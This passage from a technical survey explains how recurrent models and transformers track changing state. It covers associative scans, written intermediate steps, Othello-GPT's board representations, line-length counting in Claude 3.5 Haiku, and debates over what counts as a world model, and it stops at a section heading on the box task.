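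Full Mamba models may arrange the key-value pairs differently. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that the first layer's convolution usually moved the key's information to the next key, one token past the value. Only one of the trained models moved it to the value, as in the mechanism Koren and colleagues describe.

### Retrieval failures below capacity

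The formula gives the probability of recall for a model that has learned to store and read the pairs well. Boesch and Wee found that training may not produce such a model. Small recurrent models that could handle 32 pairs fell to chance accuracy when they had to recall one of only four pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens. This happened even at the shortest length tested, which was within the training range, and with several kinds of update, including a diagonal one.

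The same architecture was then trained with a curriculum that started with the question close to the pairs and gradually moved it away. In one case this raised accuracy from 2.1 to 100 percent, so the state had already been large enough for the task. Over ten random seeds, seven models learned the task with the curriculum, and one learned it with extra training signals but no curriculum.

Yarden and colleagues found another kind of failure in two pretrained Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. Their prompts named a person and then listed a phone book, so the model could in principle ignore all entries except that person's. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books, although the model could have identified that entry from the rest of the prompt.

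The cause is the step size $\Delta_t$, which controls both forgetting and writing. A layer multiplies its old state by $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is negative, and scales the new input by $\Delta_t$. With $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old state, and a step size of 3 keeps 5 percent. To keep one phone number in its state, the model needs large steps on that number's digits and small steps on the digits that follow.

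Yarden and colleagues copied the step sizes for the ten digits of the right number from a prompt with the word "target" into one without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the prompt with "target", and copying in the other direction lowered it to the level of the prompt without it. Multiplying the step sizes on those ten tokens by a constant could make accuracy nearly perfect or nearly zero. This shows that the state had room for the number and that the model could read it out. It is not a practical fix, because the researchers had to know which entry was the right one.

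The step size depends only on the current token's vector at that layer. Probes showed that this vector clearly reflected that the entry was the right one after one or two layers with the marker, but only after nearly ten without it. The step sizes took several more layers to reflect the same information. But the layers where better step sizes improved accuracy were early and middle ones, and some of them updated their states before their step sizes had adjusted.

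This delay may help explain why the pretrained recurrent models that Park and Yang tested made so little use of advance cues. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the architecture or ordinary training, which may give models too little practice at using distant context. The same delay could affect state tracking. When a model reads "garden" in sentence 3, the information that Mary is holding the football has to reach the vector for "garden" before a layer can use it to update the football's location. Earlier layers would record only that Mary has moved.

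## How transformers combine many updates across layers

A recurrent network applies shuffles to its state one at a time, however many there are. A transformer works on all positions at once, layer by layer, and each position can use only what other positions computed in earlier layers. A 12-layer transformer can learn to track a hundred shuffles, though it could handle only about 12 if each layer applied one more.

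### Combining shuffles in pairs

They can do this because composing shuffles is *associative*. If $ab$ means "do $a$, then $b$", then $(ab)c = a(bc)$. The shuffles have to stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way, so a model can compute the joint effect of shuffles 5 and 6 before computing the objects' arrangement after shuffle 4.

Suppose four objects start in the order ABCD, and we swap the objects in these pairs of positions, one pair after another: (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (1,2), (2,3), (1,4), (1,3), (3,4). The table shows the combined effect of each group of swaps as the order it would produce from ABCD.

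| Round | Combined effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | swaps 1–2: BCAD; swaps 3–4: BADC; swaps 5–6: DCBA; swaps 7–8: CBDA |
| 2 | swaps 1–4: CBDA; swaps 5–8: BCAD |
| 3 | swaps 1–8: BDCA |

In round 2, for example, BADC stands for exchanging the first two objects and the last two. Doing that to BCAD gives CBDA. Carrying out the swaps one by one gives the same result but takes eight steps instead of three. Each further round doubles the number of swaps the model can cover.

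If the model has to report the order after every shuffle, each position needs its own total. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the combined effect stored at position $t$ after layer $l$, starting with the single shuffle $h_{t,0} = a_t$. Each layer then computes

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1},$$

and leaves out the first factor if it would lie before the start of the sequence. Attention fetches that factor from the earlier position, and the rest of the layer multiplies the two. Position 8 covers shuffles 7 and 8 after one layer, 5 to 8 after two, and all eight after three. This procedure is called an associative scan.

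The scan stores different intermediate results from a recurrent update. After two layers, position 8 holds the combined effect of the last four shuffles, which could apply to any starting order. The current order appears there only in the last round, and the scan computes it without using the order at position 7.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can track any system with finitely many states in this way, with a number of layers that grows logarithmically with input length. Their construction needed different weights for each length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a model can use the same weights for every length if it repeats the same eight layers once per doubling of the length. For an ordinary transformer, they proved that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough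 for $n$ inputs. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144.

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on $A_5$ and recorded the last position at which each was at least 95 percent accurate. Among the best runs, doubling that position took about 4.8 extra layers. According to their fitted line, 24 layers can handle about 310 shuffles. Width helped much less, since doubling a six-layer model's width from 512 to 1,024 raised its limit only from about 23 shuffles to about 30. Depth therefore limits these models roughly as the theory predicts, although the fit alone can't show that they perform a scan.

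### Two algorithms in trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the models' internals to find the algorithm they use to track the objects' order. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles for each of $S_3$ and $S_5$, used 90 percent of them for training, and had each model predict the order after every shuffle. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a language model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2, different model sizes, or random initial weights.

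They considered four possible algorithms. A sequential algorithm would apply one shuffle per layer. A parallel one would finish in a fixed number of layers, which is possible in theory for $S_3$. The *associative algorithm* is the scan. The *parity-associative algorithm* first finds whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, then uses a scan for the remaining information. Parity takes only a few layers to compute because it depends only on the number of odd shuffles.

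To tell these apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching. They changed only the first shuffle and then, at one layer, restored the original activations at every position from the start up to some point. They measured how far the restored stretch had to extend to bring back the original answer.

In the eight-swap example, a scan passes information about the first swap from position 1 to position 2 in the first layer, to position 4 in the second, and to position 8 in the third. The shortest stretch that restores the answer therefore doubles with every layer. With a sequential algorithm, it would grow by only one position per layer.

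All the trained models that Li and colleagues analysed in this way showed the doubling pattern, but some also had a region where patching restored the answer only partly, leaving it with the wrong parity. The parity-associative algorithm would produce this error because the final position has already received the altered sequence's parity, so the patch can supply only the rest of the answer. The region disappeared when the two sequences had the same parity.

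The probing results were consistent with the patching results. In both groups, the share of orders that a linear probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth. A probe could also read parity from early layers of the parity-associative models, long before it could read the full order, whereas in the associative models it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. The parity-associative models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd shuffles. The strongest such head for $S_3$ did so at 90 percent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 percent for the strongest in an associative model.

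The evidence for two kinds of solution is strong because patching and probing show the same division. The evidence for the exact algorithms is weaker. Li and colleagues note that a model could produce these patterns and still differ from the idealized procedure in its details. They found no sign of the sequential algorithm, or of a fully parallel one for $S_3$.

### What decides which algorithm a model learns

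Changing only the order of the training examples could change whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Architecture and initial weights affected this more than model size did. GPT-2 models learned each algorithm about equally often, while Pythia models usually learned the associative one if pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

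Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned. A model first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even if it was a pretrained Pythia that would normally have learned the associative algorithm. A model first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where some shuffles tended to occur together always learned the associative algorithm. Documents made of random shuffles had no effect, so the statistical structure of the text must have mattered. Gradually lengthening the training sequences made no clear difference.

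Early in training, parity-associative models learn the parity of all 100 positions, and only then start to extend the range over which they get the full order right. Associative models improve on both together, usually learn faster, and generally remain accurate on longer sequences. Accuracy falls steeply near the training length in both groups, though in parity-associative models parity stays correct for longer than the full order does.

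### Shortcuts and what remains when they fail

Liu and colleagues call any solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length. A scan is therefore a shortcut, and it can be exact. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. The best runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on every task with finitely many states, including $S_5$.

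These models often failed on inputs unlike their training data. To compute the parity of a string of bits, attention can count the 1s and a feedforward network can then map the count to "even" or "odd". But the feedforward network has to learn the answer for each count separately, and 100 random bits rarely contain more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues raised or lowered the share of 1s without making the sequences longer, and it also fell on longer sequences. Training with randomly shifted position codes helped but did not fully solve the problem. The LSTM, a recurrent network, had perfect accuracy in all of these tests.

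Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, measured what transformers still get right after they lose track of the exact state. They trained a four-layer model on $S_4$, the 24 shuffles of four objects, for five million updates. The model gave the right order for about the first nine shuffles. Beyond position 16, it still got the parity right 99.67 percent of the time, but only 8.28 percent of those answers had the exact order. That is almost exactly 1 in 12, the rate for guessing among the 12 orders with the right parity.

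The same rule holds when the surviving information is not parity. The 12 even shuffles of four objects fall into three classes of four, and a model trained on them identified the class 99.96 percent of the time and the exact order 24.98 percent of the time. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more shuffles, a model that ignores the order of its inputs can be sure of recovering only the class. Their models seemed to ignore the order, since rearranging the earlier shuffles barely changed the later predictions. A perfect scan in four layers could cover at most 16 shuffles, which may partly explain why these four-layer models broke down much earlier than those Li and colleagues studied.

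Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters learned differently. On $A_5$, they went through a stage of tracking the positions of two of the five objects, which left three possible orders, and then tracked all five almost exactly. In networks at that earlier stage, Zhang and Li replaced three to seven dimensions of the recurrent state with values from another sequence. Over the next 50 shuffles, 90 to 99.9 percent of the predictions matched the result of applying the new shuffles to the other sequence's positions. The networks therefore used this state and kept it up to date.

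A shortcut can also come from the data. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a transformer that seemed to follow very long chains of relations between entities. Patching showed that it often inferred the last entity from the last few relations alone, so the dataset was redesigned to remove this shortcut.

A model with the scan built into its architecture does not have to learn it. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) trained such a model on $S_5$ sequences of 4 to 18 shuffles. The model kept a low error rate in tests of up to 180 shuffles and outperformed both GPT-2 and Mamba. Ordinary transformers' failures on longer sequences are therefore more likely to come from how they learn the scan than from the scan itself.

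### Writing the state into the text

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing down each intermediate result. In the eight-swap example, it would write BACD, BCAD, BCDA and so on. Each new order depends only on the last one written and the next swap, so each step takes a fixed amount of work. This makes the computation recurrent, with the latest written order as its state.

The number of written steps has to grow quickly enough with input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the length, but can track any finite set of states if it writes one step per input token.

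Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, worked out how a small GPT-2-style model carries out these steps on $A_5$. Attention heads copy the next shuffle to the position of the last written order, and feedforward networks in the late layers compute the new order. With 60 orders and 60 shuffles there are 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to any given result. Many neurons respond mainly to the combinations that lead to one particular result, which let Zhang and colleagues match 90 percent of the neurons in the last feedforward layer to a result.

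They also tested whether the model relies on what it has written. Errors in older entries had almost no effect, but an error in the latest entry reduced accuracy on the next step to 1.7 percent, the rate expected from guessing among 60 orders. The model therefore uses the latest written order as its state. After training on sequences with such errors, however, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time, so it had learned to recover the true order from somewhere else, possibly its own earlier activations.

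The text may also contain only part of the state. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written reasoning only has to contain what the next step needs, not describe the computation that produced it. When Zhang and colleagues left some orders out of the training text, a probe at the latest position could decode the next order and the two after it, each from a later layer than the one before. The model had learned to combine a few updates internally between written steps.

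A model that writes out its steps can still fail on longer inputs. After training on up to 20 shuffles, the same kind of model was 99 percent accurate on 20 shuffles, 24 percent on 24, and 0 percent on 30. Since the update is the same at every step, the model probably has trouble finding the next shuffle in a longer list. The parity experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation, because a transformer that wrote out its steps and had attention biased towards recent tokens remained accurate on longer sequences.

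### Models without training on the task

All of these models were trained on the task they were tested on. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also tests general language models without such training. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four kinds of update: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, adding to its current value, and swapping it with another variable.

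Two pretrained models, Olmo 3 and its hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers, did well when variables never changed and reached about 90 percent when new values replaced old ones. On the tasks with swaps, they were at chance at every length, even in the best of six text formats. The hybrid's architecture can represent a correct solution, so its failure must come from what it learned. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such theoretical results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

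Even when trained directly on the task, StateBench's 275-million-parameter transformers did not fully learn swaps mixed with overwriting on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Li and colleagues obtained a better result, but in StateBench each update takes several tokens of text, and the sequences can be more than twice as long as theirs.

Four proprietary models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did much better. They handled overwriting well, but their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The tests measured only the models' answers, so they do not show whether the models use a scan, written steps or something else on shorter inputs. Li and colleagues also leave open whether language models reading ordinary text use the algorithms their study found.

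Written reasoning helps such models only if they can connect each note to a place in the input. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items separated by a delimiter. The median model could count reliably up to 50 items and the best up to 627. Turning reasoning on left the median limit unchanged across 77 models, although they typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. On an object-tracking task, reasoning raised the limit severalfold. In the tracking task, a model can write an order such as BCAD next to the swap that produced it, but when all the items look the same, writing "37" does not show which item comes next.

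## Board positions and character counts inside transformers

Transformers can also learn to track a state that is never explicitly given in their training data. A transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves tracks the board, and a language model tracks the number of characters in the current line of text, which it needs to predict line breaks. Researchers have decoded both variables at successive tokens, and editing the variables changed the models' predictions.

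### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares where new discs land. It leaves out the colour changes, just as the story about Mary leaves out the football's change of location when she carries it.

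In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and it was not given the rules or the layout of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. When Li and colleagues excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, the error rate on games with that opening was still about 0.02 percent, so memorized games cannot explain the model's accuracy.

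They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27 percent on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7 percent at the seventh layer, but about 26 percent on the random network, so they could not simply compute the board from whatever information about the moves the activations preserved.

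To test whether the model used its internal representation of the board, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information from the unedited board. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

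### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced the gap between the two kinds of probe to the labels, although the gap had suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Linear probes trained on the same model to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's reached as much as 99.6 percent accuracy, up from about 75 percent.

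The labels matter so much because converting one set into the other requires a product, which a linear probe cannot compute. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $mp = 1$. Suppose a linear probe could find the colour from $m$ and $p$ with a score $w_1 m + w_2 p + b$ that is positive for black and negative for white. Adding the scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), gives $2b > 0$, but adding those for the two white cases gives $2b < 0$, a contradiction. A hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probes of 2022 could convert one set of labels into the other.

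Linear directions also made it simple to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

| Edit to one square | Errors with no edit | Errors after gradient descent | Errors after adding a vector |
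|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The board can therefore be decoded from this model, and the model uses it. It is harder to say whether the model maintains the board. The mine/theirs labels depend on whose turn it is, so after each move every unflipped disc changes its label, while flipped discs keep theirs. The model also has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it cannot process a whole game by applying one move per layer.

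Some parts of the computation are clear. A square is empty if its token has not appeared in the move list, and a probe could read this with 98.9 percent accuracy right after the first layer's attention. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. For each square, the model also has a linear direction that represents whether the latest move flipped it. Subtracting that direction for a flipped square made the model predict moves as if the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors on average compared with 1.69 without the edit. A recurrent network could use such a signal to turn the old board into the new one, but Nanda and colleagues were surprised to find it in a transformer.

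### How much of the board requires flips

A probe can get many squares right without any information about flips, because discs often keep the colour they started with. Garg measured this in the released Othello-GPT. The strictest baseline used whether a square had been played, who played it, how long ago, and a few details such as the distance to the latest move. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The baseline was right for about 80 percent of squares, while always guessing the most common label was right for 46 percent. The highest possible accuracy is 100 percent, because the moves determine the board.

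| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Headroom recovered | Nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | −30% | 89.2% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 92% | 98.5% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe did worse than a predictor that ignores flips. Adding the activations to a linear predictor that already had the list of placements did not improve its accuracy for black and white, but raised it by 18 points for mine and theirs. The mine/theirs probe must therefore have found information about flips that is not easy to get from the list of placements.

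The nonlinear result for black and white is weaker than the 2022 error rate suggests. But Garg trained on far fewer positions than the original study did, so the 45 percent is a lower bound. Adding a rough rule for guessing flips would raise the floor and lower the headroom figures.

### Rules for parts of the board

Othello-GPT sometimes works out the legal moves before it has completed its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the model's output layer would have given the right moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Near the end of a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be able to rely on a few local facts. It still uses the board, however, since edits to its internal board in late positions left only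 0.11 errors on average.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for local rules in individual neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, by their numbering, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical neuron responds when a particular diagonal line of discs makes a particular square a legal move.

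They then switched off the neurons for one such line and compared positions where that line made the square a legal move with positions where a different line did. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. The neurons' effect is therefore fairly specific, but the model's overall accuracy at predicting legal moves barely changed, so other mechanisms must contribute.

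Local rules also help build the board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work by Lin and colleagues that responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This neuron can be wrong because it does not check who owned B4 and C4 or whether D4 held a disc. The accurate board that probes find must therefore come from many such rules together with other mechanisms. Some of these mechanisms are circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones, and small decision trees cannot describe them.

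### Other models and other rules

Othello-GPT is one small network, so its internal board representation could be a peculiarity of its architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of models on the same Othello games, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent in predicting the next move. The error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, particularly when they had few games to train on.

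Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could match one model's activations to another's with up to 99 percent accuracy, even without paired examples. They regard this as much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes. The evidence is weaker than they suggest because they compared the final hidden layers, just before the output, and models that predict the same legal moves could have similar final layers without computing the board in the same way. The comparison also didn't test the effect of editing activations. It does show that good play and similar activations are not specific to one architecture.

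Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square. The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of these games, with 20 million sequences from each.

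The models stored both games' boards in nearly the same format. Adding a direction from a probe for normal Othello changed the model's moves in a game with different rules almost as effectively as adding the direction from that game's own probe. This was true even in the game with disappearing discs, where the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once with a strength they had not fully tuned, so they could have missed smaller differences between the probes.

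When the tokens were scrambled, the directions for the two games looked unrelated, but a rotation brought their similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. Applying a single rotation to the whole residual stream at almost any layer made the model continue a normal game with the correct scrambled moves. The way the model represents "C3 is mine" therefore doesn't depend on the names of the squares or the details of the update rule.

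When two games share a format, the same moves can be legal in both but lead to different boards. The best prediction then weights each game's legal moves by how likely that game is. Chawla and colleagues found a signal in the middle layers for which game the model was playing, and changing that signal changed which rules the model applied. The boards overlapped where the rules agreed and differed at squares where the rules were likely to conflict.

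### Counting the characters in a line

Othello-GPT learned one artificial task, whereas *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines a state that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model from Anthropic, uses for ordinary text. Many documents, such as source code and old emails, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters since the last one, the usual line width and the length of the next word. Its input is a sequence of token IDs, which give none of these directly.

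In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 characters with the preceding space and the full stop, so the model correctly predicts a line break. When the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model continues the line.

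Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, similar to a helix. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation between these averages. A linear probe could also predict the count after an early layer with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but that accuracy does not imply that the model stores the count along one direction, with larger counts further out.

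A curve that bends through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any vector very long. On a straight line, the 150 counts would either lie too close together to tell apart or need very long vectors at one end. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curved representation is still somewhat imprecise, since probes that chose among the 150 counts were off by about 5 characters.

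To show that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

The researchers changed the model's character count at the last two tokens in three early layers, giving the earlier token a correspondingly smaller count. Changing only the six dimensions containing the curve that represents the count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Removing these dimensions substantially raised the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

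### How the count changes from token to token

The first layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku makes a new estimate of the character count at every token by attending to the earlier tokens in the line. It cannot add each new token's length to the previous total, because its attention heads read only the token embeddings, which contain no totals.

Several heads together estimate the number of characters in the current line. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, until the line break is out of its range. The amount of attention on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far, and the head converts this to characters at about four per token. Suppose a head attends only to the line break for 5 tokens and can then spread its attention over 10 more. While it attends only to the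 line break, it contributes an estimate of about 20 characters. Once the line break is out of range, it contributes about 60. The head then adjusts its estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

Each head alone gives only a crude estimate of the character count, but the heads cover different ranges. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the second layer build on this estimate in a similar way, and eleven heads from the two layers together reach 0.97. The count therefore stays roughly correct from token to token, even though the model mostly recomputes it.

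Gurnee and colleagues exploited this mechanism by inserting the string "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break then also attended to "@@", and the model no longer favoured a line break. In files that list changes to code, "@@" marks positions and can be a sensible place to start counting. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones were mainly symbols from code or separators.

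### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the width of each completed line at the token for its line break. Certain attention heads then compare that width with the current count. A simplified version with two dimensions shows how. Place count $i$ at the angle $i\theta$ on a circle, and width $k$ at the angle $k\theta$. If the head rotates the count by a further $\varepsilon\theta$, the product of query and key is

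$$q \cdot k_{\text{key}} = \cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big),$$

which is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same head therefore works for lines of any width within its range. Along a single straight direction, the product would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

The real heads do this with the higher-dimensional curves. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs that differ by the head's preferred distance. One head cannot measure the distance alone. For example, the first one Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Other heads have different preferred distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates these cases.

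Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a case that needed a line break above one that did not 91 percent of the time. They did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, which matters because lines in real documents are rarely all the same length.

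### The same geometry in open models

Todd, Haklay and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026). Removing its three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained small additional sets of weights, either to predict line breaks or only to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix.

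| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error without using the model's output. But copying the improved helix into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions. The original model needs these dimensions, but an accurate state is of limited use unless later computations are adapted to it.

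Other models and tasks use related mechanisms. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct compares its current position with a goal length in the same way on tasks such as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that size alone did not determine how well they predicted line breaks.

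### Is a decodable board a world model?

Critics object that a model can pass all these tests with a collection of local rules that do not form a coherent representation of the world. Next-move accuracy cannot settle this, because two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones three moves later. A model that confuses the two boards makes no mistake until their legal moves differ.

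In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed tests for such confusions. A model should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and if the sequences lead to different states, it should accept some continuation after only one of them. A transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan nearly always proposed legal turns but did poorly on these tests, and it often failed to reach its destination after forced detours. In Othello, a model trained on random games did much better on the tests than one trained on championship games. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that a model trained on championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for one trained on random games.

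Vafa and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a test of a model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. They trained existing models on small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the state. A model that organizes its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for two histories that lead to the same state. Models that predicted planetary orbits well did not generalize according to Newton's laws when trained to predict forces. In Othello, models tended to give similar answers for different boards that had the same legal next moves.

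Local rules and a board representation are compatible, though. Many of the rules that Singh and colleagues found take the state of the board as their input, and trees trained on the board decoded from the model's activations worked about as well as trees trained on the true board. Editing the encoded board also changes the model's moves as the rules of the game require, which would be surprising if the board were a by-product. This evidence doesn't guarantee that the encoded board is right for every possible game. A probe with 99.6 percent accuracy per square gets about one square wrong in every four boards, and one wrong disc can affect which moves are legal much later.

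Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. In 2025, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello study, proposed a definition based on a network's internal activations rather than its accuracy. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say it has a model of the game.

In their definition, a function $\alpha$ turns the world $W$ into the network's input. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, and the second part, $f_2$, turns those into the output. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world and $g$ from the activations, that give the same description:

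$$\varphi(W) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(W))\big).$$

For Othello, $\alpha$ maps a game to its list of moves, $\varphi$ gives the board in mine/theirs form, and $g$ is the linear probe. The world model is *learned* only if no function as simple as $g$ could compute the same board description directly from the input. The network *uses* the world model if the network's output can be computed from that description.

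Whether a square on the Othello board is occupied fails the condition on learning. It is a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe for empty squares shows nothing that the network had to learn. Who owns each disc meets the condition because ownership depends on the flips. The character count should also meet it, since the tokens to include depend on where the last line break was. Garg's floor turns this yes-or-no condition into a measurement.

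The definition does not require a network to simulate the effects of actions, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left for later work. Chawla and colleagues likewise use "world model" for a representation from which the current state can be recovered, whereas in reinforcement learning the term refers to a model that predicts what an action will do. Othello-GPT has a world model by this standard, at least approximately. The tests by Vafa and colleagues are stricter, and a model that represents the board accurately in typical games can still fail them if its board is wrong after unusual games.

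## How language models follow objects that move in a text

In Othello, every disc can matter for the next move, whereas most facts in a story never matter again. A language model cannot predict which facts will matter. It could track every object as it processes the text, or compute only what a question requires once the question appears.

The *box task*, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023, can show which of these a model does. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, a story distributes objects among seven numbered boxes. Up to twelve operations then put in, remove or move objects, and the text breaks off at a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". A smaller example with three boxes looks like this:

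| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | key | lamp | coin |
| Put the ring into Box 1. | key | lamp, ring | coin |
| Remove the coin from Box 2. | key | lamp, ring | empty |
| Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | lamp, ring, key | empty |

The model should continue with the lamp, the ring and the key, in any order.

This is easier than the football story because every operation names the object and the box, so an object's final location depends only on the last sentence that mentions it.

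### Binding objects to boxes by their order

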